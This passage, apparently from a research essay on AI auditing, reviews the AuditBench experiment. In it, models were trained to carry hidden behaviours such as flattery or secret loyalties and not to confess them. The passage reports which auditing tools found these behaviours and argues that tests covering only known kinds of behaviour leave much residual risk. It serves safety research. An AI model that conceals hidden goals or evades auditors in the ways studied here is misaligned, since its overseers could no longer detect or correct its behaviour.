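A real inspector wouldn't know which secret to ask about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent that didn't know the behaviour questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, some of which came from an earlier auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025).

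The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations. The most useful extra tool used another language model to write many different texts for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that relied on the target's internals did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had installed the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on some models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On models trained on example conversations, its benefit was modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that acquires a hidden behaviour by accident.

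Allowing ten guesses inflates the success rates. An agent with the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without questioning the model, a higher rate than with any of the tools. Every model tested also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### What a clean search is worth

If a better method identified all 14 behaviours in every run, a thousand more runs on the same models would add little evidence that it can find other kinds of behaviour, because the sample size is still 14 kinds. Those 14 aren't a random sample of the kinds a model might have, since researchers can include only behaviours they have thought of and know how to install. Even if they were, the method could still miss up to 19% of kinds at 95% confidence (solving (1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.05, where p is the share missed,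 gives p ≈ 0.19).

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a sensible partial remedy, which is to train a probe on one type of lie and test it on three others. This shows whether the probe can generalise, but only to types of lie that someone has thought of. Cooney and colleagues point out that to build a test model that lies, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that somebody already has a way to detect.

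A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of a kind her tests cover, and a 5% chance that it has one of a kind nobody has thought to test. Her tests catch 95% of the first kind and none of the second, and they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a hidden behaviour is

(0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5.5%

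Her tests have cut the chance of a hidden behaviour of a kind she tested for from 5% to about 0.3%. But they have cut the overall risk only from 10% to 5.5%, and even perfect tests for those kinds would have left it at 5.3%. To reduce the remaining risk, she needs an argument that doesn't depend on a list of kinds, such as a proof at a choke point, a check like the one on the depth of a leaf, or a low-probability estimate of the sort ARC hopes to make.
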